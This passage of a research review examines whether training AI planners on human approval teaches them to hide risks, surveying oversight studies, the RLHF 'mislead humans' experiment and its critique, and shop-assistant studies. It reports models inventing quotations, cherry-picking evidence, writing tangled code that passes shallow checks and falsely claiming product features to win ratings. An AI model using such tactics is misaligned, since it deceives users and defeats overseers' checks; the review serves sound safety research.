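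Hossain and colleagues warn that if a summary like the one in C3 is confident but wrong, reviewers may rely on it and stop checking. They call for a study that shows people deliberately wrong summaries.

An earlier experiment comes fairly close to that study. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Green ticks marked requirements as met based on the agent's own reasoning, so the reviewer also saw a tick when the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement.

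Twelve employees of a large technology company used this interface and a more basic one to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct. Their accuracy was about the same with both. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the basic one. With so few people, the uncertainty range for that difference extends almost to zero. I still take it seriously as a hint about plan descriptions, because a tidy list of declared risks looks much like a list of green ticks.

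In an earlier study with 12 other people, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants caught 65% of wrong answers with an interface that showed assumptions, the best result of any design, and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The comparison is rough because the tasks weren't balanced between designs, but it suggests that disclosure can help reviewers when the disclosed assumption is the one that matters.

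### When nothing signals an error

When a plan omits a risk, nothing in it warns the reviewer. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this problem in finished code. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code sometimes had a defect that the automatic checks missed. In one billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the defect, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would.

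Participants left 43 of 71 such defects unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Laziness explains little of this, because in 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. Often the check was too general, such as asking the agent whether its code was right.

Participants improved with experience, though. They resolved 28% of the silent defects in the study's first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first-round solutions had performed. Their confidence barely changed, but they targeted their checks better. This supports the economists' objection that reviewers who learn about outcomes become harder to fool.

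Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial verification tasks and proxy measures. Real reviewers may know the system better or be able to ask a colleague, but they may also have many other requests waiting. It's hard to say whether they would make more or fewer errors than reviewers in the studies.

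### Whether a stated risk costs approval

So far the evidence mostly shows that reviewers miss things, not that a declared risk puts them off.

In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said their permission decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, the task and the environment. They also cared about whether they could undo the action. A planner might therefore gain as much from overstating how easily the company can roll back a migration as from understating the chance of an outage. But people's accounts of how they decide may differ from what they do when tired, and the same practitioners said that time and fatigue affect how closely they monitor an agent.

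*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) measured the effect of disclosure more directly, though on a different subject, in an experiment with 500 people. Telling people about the risks of using language models for health information lowered their trust in the models, particularly when the risks concerned health, but did not make them more confident about when to rely on a model. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust. If reviewers of plans respond similarly, a frank description of a plan's risks would lower approval without helping them tell good plans from bad ones. However, the participants read about the risks of a whole class of tools, and a specific warning, such as an 8% chance of an outage on Saturday night, gives a reviewer more information for judging a plan.

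### Confident and hedged wording

Researchers have studied the wording of answers much more than the contents of plans. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people about obscure capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI system's answer. The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on about 90% of answers that opened by expressing certainty, and looked up about 90% of those that opened by expressing doubt.

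They also relied on about 90% of answers that said nothing about certainty. For planners, this may be the most useful result in the study, because it suggests that leaving out doubts about a migration could work just as well as claiming that it is safe.

The participants had only the wording to go on, so it was sensible to check answers that expressed doubt. But if a developer had trained the system on whether people relied on its answers, their checking would have penalised every expression of doubt, including the accurate ones.

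In a second experiment, new participants played 50 rounds with feedback after each one. In one version, the system gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants scored worse with this system than with one whose wording always matched its accuracy, even in the later rounds, when both systems' wording was reliable. Zhou and colleagues also examined the comparisons that developers use for training and found that human raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

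Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how confident wording affects people's judgement of facts. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, telling some to sound cautious and others authoritative. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality and another marked errors. The researchers themselves then checked a subset of the outputs.

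Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. With the cautious texts, they reported more factual errors than in texts written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers' own check found fewer. In other words, the cautious writing was more accurate and looked less accurate. (Telling models to be cautious also made them refuse more often, so the researchers left refusals out of this comparison.)

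Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality ratings. They point out that an assertive tone may raise quality ratings, or good answers may simply sound more assertive. They also found that one model sounded less assertive than another at the same level of rated quality, so raters don't always require an assertive tone.

The bias can carry over into a reward model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had reward models rate answers with high or low confidence scores attached. The models tended to rate answers higher when the stated confidence was high, regardless of how good the answers were.

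All of these measurements come from models from 2024 or earlier, and raters' tastes may have changed since then. More recent writers often take the result as given. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that the same preference for confident, task-completing answers teaches agents to proceed when they should stop and ask. The argument is plausible, but their evidence for the preference comes from earlier work on chatbots.

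A larger difficulty is that hedging differs from disclosing a risk. "The move might possibly cause some problems" is hedged and gives the reviewer almost no information. "There is an 8% chance of an outage longer than an hour" discloses the risk and sounds confident. If raters mainly dislike vague wording, training could push a planner towards the second sentence, which would be an improvement. The wording studies support the argument about planners only to the extent that reviewers dislike bad news as well as vague wording.

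### Declared costs in public works

Public works provide a long record of projects whose cost one party estimated before another decided whether to build. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated cost of 258 transport projects at the time of the decision to build with their final construction cost, adjusted for inflation. The projects were in 20 countries and worth about $90 billion.

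Nearly nine in ten projects cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. The average overrun was 45% for rail projects, 34% for tunnels and bridges, and 20% for roads.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that promoters had understated costs on purpose to get their projects approved, because other explanations seemed unlikely. They reasoned that honest errors should make estimates too high about as often as too low. Better methods should also have reduced the errors over time, but estimates were no more accurate at the end of the 70-year period than at the start. They doubted that over-optimism was the cause because experienced forecasters should have learned from their mistakes. The researchers had no record of anyone's intentions for the 258 projects, but they cited interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which forecasters described having to revise their figures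 until their superiors were satisfied.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) objected strongly in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*, arguing that a statistical pattern in overruns can't establish that anyone lied. They also disputed the baseline used to measure overruns. A project often changes between the first decision to build and the contract, as designers work out the details and governments add requirements. Measuring from the early estimate counts all the resulting cost growth as an overrun, while measuring from the contract gives a smaller figure.

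In the migration example, suppose the planner declares twelve hours for one database, and after approval the company decides to move a second one. If the work takes twenty-four hours, the planner did not understate the time.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in the same year, in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, that the decision to build is the right baseline for judging whether decision-makers had good information. I think they are right when the question is what an approver knew at the time of approval. But Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui are also right that the size of the gap doesn't explain its cause. Some growth in a project is foreseeable, and an estimate that ignores it is too low, but other growth comes from choices that nobody had made when the estimate was prepared.

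### Underestimates without dishonesty

Projects can also fall short of their estimates without anyone lying. Eliasson and Fosgerau's *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (2013) showed that if decision-makers tend to choose projects with favourable estimates, the chosen projects will do worse than estimated on average, even when the estimates as a whole are unbiased.

Suppose five planners each propose a migration that would really take 30 hours. Their estimates are honest and right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of six hours. If the company picks the plan with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 23 hours, so the work will run over by an average of seven hours, or 30%. The average overrun is 3.4 hours with two planners and 9.2 hours with ten.

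I made up the size of the errors, so it means nothing that 30% is close to the figure for transport projects. The more interesting result is that the chosen estimate is usually too low, even when all the estimates are honest. If half of all estimates are too low, the lowest of three will be too low 87.5% of the time, because it is too high only when all three are.

The other arguments against honest error don't rule out selection either. Its effect could last for 70 years if estimates stayed imprecise and decision-makers kept preferring low ones, because forecasters who were right on average would have no bias to correct. But this doesn't refute the charge of lying, and Wachs's interviews are hard to reconcile with the view that selection explains everything. The effect can also be weaker for the many public projects that face a yes-or-no decision without several similar rivals.

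Knowing whether the estimates for rejected projects were also too low would help separate selection from lying, but nobody built those projects, so nobody knows what they would have cost. A developer testing an AI planner, however, can run rejected plans in a test environment and compare their declared hours with the hours they take.

If the developer trains the planner on approved plans, the planner can also learn to underestimate risk and cost habitually, even if its original errors were honest, because too many of those plans will contain estimates that happened to be low.

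The transport figures cover only projects that went ahead, so under any of the explanations above, they can't show that a lower estimate made approval more likely. The same overruns would appear if forecasters were simply optimistic and governments ignored the estimates.

### What the studies measure for plans

For AI plans and actions, the best-supported part of the premise is that reviewers miss problems. They trust plausible plans that can't work, and the approval study suggests that they let more unsafe actions through when they have fewer facts. The evidence that they reject plans for declaring a risk or cost is much weaker. For AI plans, there is only a correlation between perceived risk and trust, and the rest is inferred from evidence about health warnings, hedged answers and railway costs.

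The size of that effect matters because the less reviewers mind a declared risk, the fewer omissions they have to catch to remove the incentive to leave risks out. None of these studies shows how much the head of operations would mind a declared risk.

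## Experiments with human evaluators: the 2024 study and its re-examination

Problems that reviewers miss affect a planner's training only if training finds and reinforces them. The best-known experiment on whether this happens is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on stand-ins for human approval and had people judge the outputs before and after training. After training, people approved more wrong outputs, and the models had barely improved at their tasks. A re-examination of the code has since cast doubt on what caused this.

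The models answered reading comprehension questions and wrote short programs, but did not write plans. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could count how often people approved wrong ones.

In much of the earlier work on misleading models, researchers caused the misbehaviour deliberately, for example by telling a model to deceive people or by training it on flawed examples. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training would produce it by accident. The later dispute is largely about how ordinary their training was.

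### A reading test and a programming test

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of long passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

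Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. Llama-2-7B learned the reading task by imitating 531 example answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B learned the programming task by imitating 2,148 example programs. The researchers then trained each model further with PPO, using one of these rewards:

- **Task-specific reward (reading):** a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on 8,525 answers with arguments, taken from an earlier study of AI debate.
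- **General reward (reading):** a reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to their prompt and pick the better one.
- **Programming reward:** 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward was designed by hand to imitate human judgement, because no large enough set of human verdicts on programs existed. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The two-test rule's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. True correctness had a lower correlation with their verdicts, at 0.49.

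For the final judgements, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork for the reading task and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. They had started with 45 and 20 evaluators, but dropped those who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model. Evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each dataset without knowing which version of the model had written them, and earned more for correct verdicts.

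Evaluators on the reading task could see the passage but had only three minutes, far too little to read its 3,700 words. Those on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on tests they made up. All evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct from 0% to 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval.

### More approval without more correct answers

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False approval rate, before → after |
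|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained on the task-specific reward.

The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The reading task had only one wrong option per question, so evaluators saw the same wrong answer in both cases, with a different argument. The rise of about 24 points therefore comes from the arguments. This is the study's most relevant result for planners, because it is close to a comparison of two descriptions of the same bad plan.

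Overall approval rose much less than approval of wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, for example, overall approval rose 6 points and approval of wrong answers rose 24. If about half of the answers were wrong, as the accuracy figures suggest, evaluators must have become less willing to approve right answers. Training seems to have made wrong answers more convincing and also made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

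Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% with the programming reward, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. Evaluators also put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes for both models, and programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

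Evaluators were also more confident in their mistakes after the model's training. On the reading task, they more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence. On the programming task, they mostly went no higher than 75%, perhaps because they knew how easily bugs can go unnoticed.

### How the outputs misled people

On the reading task, the starting model already made up evidence, but often so badly that evaluators noticed. The trained model made up evidence more convincingly. On a question about open-access publishing, it argued for the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed, citing the statistics as a reason.

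The trained model also picked out lines that favoured its answer. One question asked whether the rulers in a science fiction story were robots or aliens. Both versions of the model wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story in support, but only the trained model's quotations convinced the evaluator. A planner could similarly report one successful trial run of a migration and leave out two failed ones.

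Training also made smaller changes to the model's arguments. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which helped evaluators spot wrong answers. The trained model stuck to its choice, which removed that clue, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

On the programming task, evaluators wrote their tests after training, yet the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3%. The starting model had put its faulty step in a separate function, where the evaluator could find it. The trained model had written tangled loops and conditions, so the evaluator relied on a few simple tests, which the program passed.

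The trained model also avoided code that evaluators searched for first, such as lines that might read past the end of a list. An AI planner could similarly learn to include a rollback step and a named contact in every plan description because reviewers look for them, even if the plan is flawed in other ways.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch wrong programs with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when the prompt contained a trigger. On their own trained model, it did little better than guessing. The trained model may not have represented its wrong programs as wrong, or the detector may have been measuring the wrong thing. Developers who try to detect understated risks from a planner's internal activity could face the same problem.

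### Training on the right answers instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose this time, and the false approval rate rose much less than before. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts more closely.

In the reading task, the reward depended only on which option the model chose, so training did not improve its arguments, and evaluators often answered that they weren't sure. A planner rewarded only for accurate risk figures might likewise produce accurate figures with unpersuasive explanations.

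The control shows that the training procedure could improve the models and that the earlier rewards caused the misleading outputs. It doesn't show which flaws in those rewards were responsible, because rewarding true correctness removes all of them at once, including people's tendency to believe persuasive arguments and any gaps in the information available to the reward model.

### Faults in the training setup

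The gaps turned out to be large. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 post in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reran part of the training.

They had meant to build on the study, and their first run reproduced the pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. But the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions, and the starting model that came with the published code already chose B 88.5% of the time. These results made them suspicious enough to read the code closely.

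They found that neither the reward models nor the model in training had enough information to do the reading task properly. During training, both reward models saw the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

During training, the model received at most 482 tokens of the story, less than a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the question. It classified 88.6% of the training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages as insufficient. GPT-4o may have misclassified some passages, but it answered over 90% of the questions correctly when given the full passage.

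So for most questions, the model had to guess, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. The only reliable way to get more reward was to argue better, so training was unlikely to improve accuracy much.

The programming setup had milder faults. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and held the model's programs to 384 tokens, a limit that may have encouraged dense programs that are harder for people to read. But Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

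The paper's main text doesn't mention that the reward models were not given the story. An appendix table omits the story from their inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model in training, which was given part of it. Readers could hardly have worked out the setup from this.

### The repaired run

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading task that used the general reward. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B because it could take in more text. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and asked the model in training to reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original study had asked for the answer first.

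Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. In the original setup, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (An appendix gives 36% and 70% for the repaired run. It also describes an early dip while the model was learning to finish its answers in the required format, so not every change in accuracy reflects better reading.)

This result is good evidence that training on a reward model of human preferences can improve accuracy when the reward model has the information it needs to judge answers. It is weaker evidence about whether such training misleads people, because nobody showed the repaired model's answers to human evaluators. The model is right 72% of the time, but its wrong answers might be more convincing than before, which would raise the false approval rate (the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept).

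The repaired run also covered only one of the three original settings. Chandna and colleagues expected the task-specific reward to have the same faults but didn't train on it, and they did no repaired run for programming. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and they had little computing time.

A judge can have all the information it needs and still miss an error. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic word problems, with another AI model as the judge. Training on the judge's scores left the small model's accuracy flat, while training on the right answers raised it by 5.4 points (uncertainty range 1.3 to 9.6). The gap between the two resembles the one in Wen and colleagues' control run, but here a missing story can't explain it. In one example, the small model added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41, and the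 judge accepted the answer, although checking it took one line of addition. People might catch such an error more easily than the AI judge did.

### Restoring the missing information

The repaired run changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran another version to separate their effects. They kept the newer model and the new instructions, but again hid the story from the reward model and cut it short for the model in training. If missing information were enough to cause the original result, that result should have reappeared.

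Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected of a model that mostly has to guess, but the reward hacking did not return. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore have made a difference, and Chandna and colleagues didn't test which.

This is hard to reconcile with a claim elsewhere in the write-up that the reward hacking in the original was entirely due to the missing information. The full story clearly accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but the extra run suggests that reward hacking required more than missing information, perhaps a weaker model or a format that made the model commit to an answer before reasoning.

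Their test for reward hacking was also narrow, because it counted only cases where the reward rose while accuracy fell. Accuracy on a two-option question can't fall far when it starts near 50%, and in the original study it had dropped by only about two points. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy hardly changed. If a model's accuracy stayed at chance while its arguments became more persuasive, the narrower test would not count this as reward hacking, but the model would still mislead people. Checking whether this happened would require human evaluators, and the extra run had none.

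The new instructions may also have helped by describing a checker that marks whether each of the model's quotations appears word for word in the story, and by telling the reward model not to trust quotations that fail. If the checker was active when the story was hidden, the reward model still had some protection against invented evidence, one of the original model's main tactics. It would have been like a reviewer who can't read the database logs but can see whether the planner has quoted them correctly.

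### The original authors' defence

The version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 includes a response from the original authors, which seems to be their only public reply so far.

They said that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, meant to simulate flawed supervision, and that they had not prompted the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They also argued that the reward models' flaws differed enough from those of real evaluators that deceiving people counted as unintended.

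They responded to the criticism about the missing story by saying that real people can't check a long article against every argument in the time they have, and that earlier studies had also used judges without access to the text. They said truncation was common in popular training software but accepted that leading laboratories probably had the resources to avoid it. They conceded that intention is a matter of degree and that people could disagree about where to draw the line.

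The strongest point concerns human evaluators. The study's evaluators had the passages and took no part in the training, but the model's arguments still fooled them more often after it was trained. Whatever earned those arguments high scores from a reward model without access to the passages also worked on these evaluators.

The rest of the defence is less convincing. The paper had presented its training as standard practice and contrasted it with studies that used rewards designed to be hacked. If the reward models were meant to be blind, the paper should have said so. The comparison with earlier studies is also inexact. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the work that supplied the human verdicts had help, including a tool for verifying quotations. The need to save human time doesn't explain why the model in training was given less than a tenth of the story.

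Chandna and colleagues accept the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider the risk plausible for future models. But they argue that this experiment shows little about how strong the effect is in ordinary training, and that its numbers are probably much too high.

### From a hidden story to a future outage

If a reading test hides the story from the judge, the developer can fix that mistake by pasting in the text. No such text exists for the outage risk of a migration, so judges may normally have to assess declared risks without being able to check them against a source.

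This isn't enough to conclude that the original result applies to planners. The extra run hid the story again, but reward hacking, at least as Chandna and colleagues defined it, did not appear. A model can mislead a judge who can't check its claims, as Lang and colleagues' theorem about partial observation also implies, but whether it does depends on other parts of the setup.

Migration plans also contain many details that someone could check, such as the size of the database, whether a backup exists and the results of a trial run. Giving the reward model records of these facts would be much like giving evaluators the story. The outage estimate would remain uncertain, but it would be harder for the planner to support a 2% figure with invented evidence.

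The reading experiments also leave out an important combination of what the model and its judge can see:

| | Reward model sees the story | Reward model doesn't see the story |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training sees the full story | Repaired run: accuracy rose from 49% to 72% | Nobody ran this |
| Model in training sees a fragment | Nobody ran this | Original run: accuracy fell slightly, and people approved more wrong answers. Extra run: accuracy stayed near chance, with no test on people |

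A planner that has inspected the servers and writes for a reviewer who has only its description belongs in the top right cell. It could tell the truth, which Wen and colleagues' model could not do on most questions, and the truth may be easier to argue for consistently. But it would also know which facts to leave out. Developers would learn more about planners from running this version with human evaluators than from repairing the original again.

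In the bottom right cell, the planner has no good basis for a risk figure either. The reading experiment is then a reason to worry about confident guesses, because training could teach the planner to argue convincingly for "2%" even though it never worked out a higher number.

The programming result probably applies to AI planners better than the reading results do, because the known faults affect it less. The model was rewarded for passing two simple checks, chosen because evaluators relied on similar ones. After training, its wrong programs also passed checks that the evaluators devised themselves. Flawed plans may pass review in the same way if reviewers use a short, predictable checklist. But the reward came from tests on the program rather than from anyone's approval, and the model wrote no description of its own work. The result supports the general idea that models can learn to exploit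 shallow checks, but it offers no direct evidence about declared risks or costs.

The source of the approvals may also matter. Chandna and colleagues distinguish feedback from hired annotators, the subject of their critique, from feedback from a product's own users. They say that training on user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people. A head of operations who approves her own company's migration is a user, so the experiments closest to her situation are those that train a model on the satisfaction of the people it advises. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) did this with simulated buyers' ratings.

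## Experiments in which a model advises before a decision

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained language models as assistants in a simulated shop. The customer depends on the assistant's description of the products, and rates the service before finding out whether the purchase was a good one. This setup is closer to plan review than the reading and programming tests are, because the assistant usually knows the truth and can either report it or not. An assistant that knows which televisions have the right screen is much like a planner that knows the outage risk.

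### The simulated shop

In each scenario, a customer chooses among three products of one type, such as televisions or dishwashers. Each product has a price and eight features. Only the assistant has the full table of features, though the customer sees the prices in some scenarios. Some entries in the table read "not specified", so the assistant doesn't always know every feature either.

The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. After talking to the assistant, the customer buys one of the products or leaves with nothing. Liang and colleagues score the result as follows:

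- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a product that meets the requirement scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

In one scenario, a table listed three televisions. The $1,860 and $1,438 sets had 8K resolution, but the table gave no resolution for the $1,010 set. Buying the $1,438 set scores 1, buying the $1,860 set scores 0.77, and buying the $1,010 set scores −1 if it turns out to lack 8K resolution. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

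A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It chose what to buy and compared the service in two shops to supply the preferences for training. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, trained on 10,000 comparisons for each setting. The other settings were restaurant recommendations and online courses.

### Foresight and hindsight

A customer who rates the assistant right after the conversation is partly rating a prediction about the product. Liang and colleagues define the foresight value as the average utility the customer expects, given what she believes after the conversation. The hindsight value averages the same utilities using probabilities from a model of the world that doesn't depend on what the assistant told her.

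In the earlier example, the migration was worth 5.2 on average at its real outage risk of 8%. If the description lists the risk as 2% and the head of operations believes it, the same calculation gives a foresight value of 8.8, compared with 5.2 if the description lists 8%. The hindsight value is 5.2 in both cases.

The planner can therefore change one number in the text and raise the foresight value by 3.6 without improving the plan. Lang and colleagues' theorem covers cases where the evaluator misses part of what has already happened. This problem is broader, because a reviewer who has seen everything so far could still mispredict Saturday night.

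Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and some outcomes are too harmful to allow. In Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a model instead simulates what follows the customer's decision, and the rater sees the result before giving feedback. With partial hindsight, the rater learns only whether the purchased product meets the requirement, while oracle hindsight gives the rater the full information.

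The simulator can make mistakes without giving the assistant a reason to lie, provided that it doesn't base its simulation on the assistant's claims. A migration simulator that took its outage probability from the planner's description would give the planner such a reason. If the planner stated a 2% risk of an outage, the simulator would produce outages 2% of the time, and if that figure was too low, the reviewer would underestimate the risk even with hindsight.

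### Training on each kind of feedback

These are the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Algorithm | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

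Training on immediate feedback produced assistants that received nearly perfect ratings but gave very poor advice. Average utility was −0.71, and only a purchase that fails the customer's requirement scores below zero, so at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. Utility fell during training while satisfaction rose. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern.

Hindsight training made the average utility positive, even when the small assistant's own model ran the simulations. But a customer who always left the shop without buying anything would score 0, so an average of 0.18 is only a modest improvement on having no assistant.

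The effects also spread beyond the shop. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on questions about made-up information was 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after hindsight training. Immediate feedback therefore did only slight damage on this test, compared with severe damage in the shop, where the false claims had earned the reward.

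### How people rated the two assistants

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Half used the version trained on immediate feedback, and half used the version trained with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and received answers the models had written in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Afterward, participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

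| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Although one assistant gave much worse advice, the immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, which is well within what chance would produce with about 100 people per group. People's immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant tended to be higher when the true utility was higher, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other assistant.

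A head of operations could likewise be as happy with a misleading plan description as with an accurate one until Saturday night. That is bad for the approval gate, but it also weakens the argument about training, because if these ratings had been the reward, the misleading assistant would have gained almost nothing over the accurate one.

The way the researchers collected the feedback may be part of the explanation. The training data came from comparisons between two shops, while each person in this study used only one assistant. A customer who sees one shop offering a suitable television for $1,010 and another offering one for $1,438 has a reason to prefer the first, but a customer who sees only the second offer may be satisfied with it. If the same applies to plans, asking reviewers to choose between two descriptions could reward understatement more than asking them to rate each description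 separately.

Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer's comparisons against people's. Thirty people judged each of ten scenarios, and the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten. This result is encouraging, but it is also compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%.

### False claims and the model's beliefs

*Machine Bullshit*, by mostly the same team, examined what the assistants trained on immediate feedback had learned to tell customers. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to the truth.

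The researchers took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 shop scenarios and made three versions of its entry in the assistant's table. The required feature was present in one version, absent in another and not specified in the third. Another model then classified what the assistant had claimed about the feature. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B:

| Required feature in the table | Assistant claimed it was present, before training | After training |
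|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7B changed similarly, rising from 22.3% to 79.1% when the table didn't specify the feature and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the feature was absent.

After training, a claim that a product had a feature was weak evidence that it did. The three versions were equally common, so these figures imply that about 73% of such claims before training were about products listed as having the feature. After training, the share was 39%, barely above the 33% expected from picking an entry at random.

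After training, the assistant made false claims most often when it had no information. It had reported the feature as uncertain in 62.3% of the unspecified cases before training, but did so in only 9.7% afterwards. There was the same worry in the reading experiment about a planner that never worked out its outage risk.

The researchers also tested whether the assistants had lost track of the truth or had stopped reporting it. To estimate an assistant's belief, they asked it a multiple-choice question about whether a product had the feature and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They then compared that probability with what the assistant had told the customer.

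The Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the assistant's belief, a number from 0 to 1, and its claim, coded as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Suppose an assistant's beliefs that four products have a feature are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it claims the feature for the first two and denies it for the others, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims the feature for one of the first two and one of the last two, and denies it for the others, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. An assistant that always claimed the opposite of its belief would also get 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. The index therefore measures indifference to those beliefs, and the sign of r distinguishes honesty from consistent lying.

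*Machine Bullshit* reports that the index rose from 0.379 before training to 0.665 after it. The correlation between belief and claim fell from about 0.62 to 0.34. At a given level of belief, the trained assistants were more likely to claim that a feature was present, and the increase was especially large when the belief was low. An assistant could thus indicate in the multiple-choice question that a television probably lacked 8K resolution, but tell the customer that the television had it.

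The researchers conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. This seems the best reading of the evidence, but comparing claims at the same level of belief doesn't show how much those beliefs had changed. The belief question also offered only "yes" and "no", even when the table didn't determine the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

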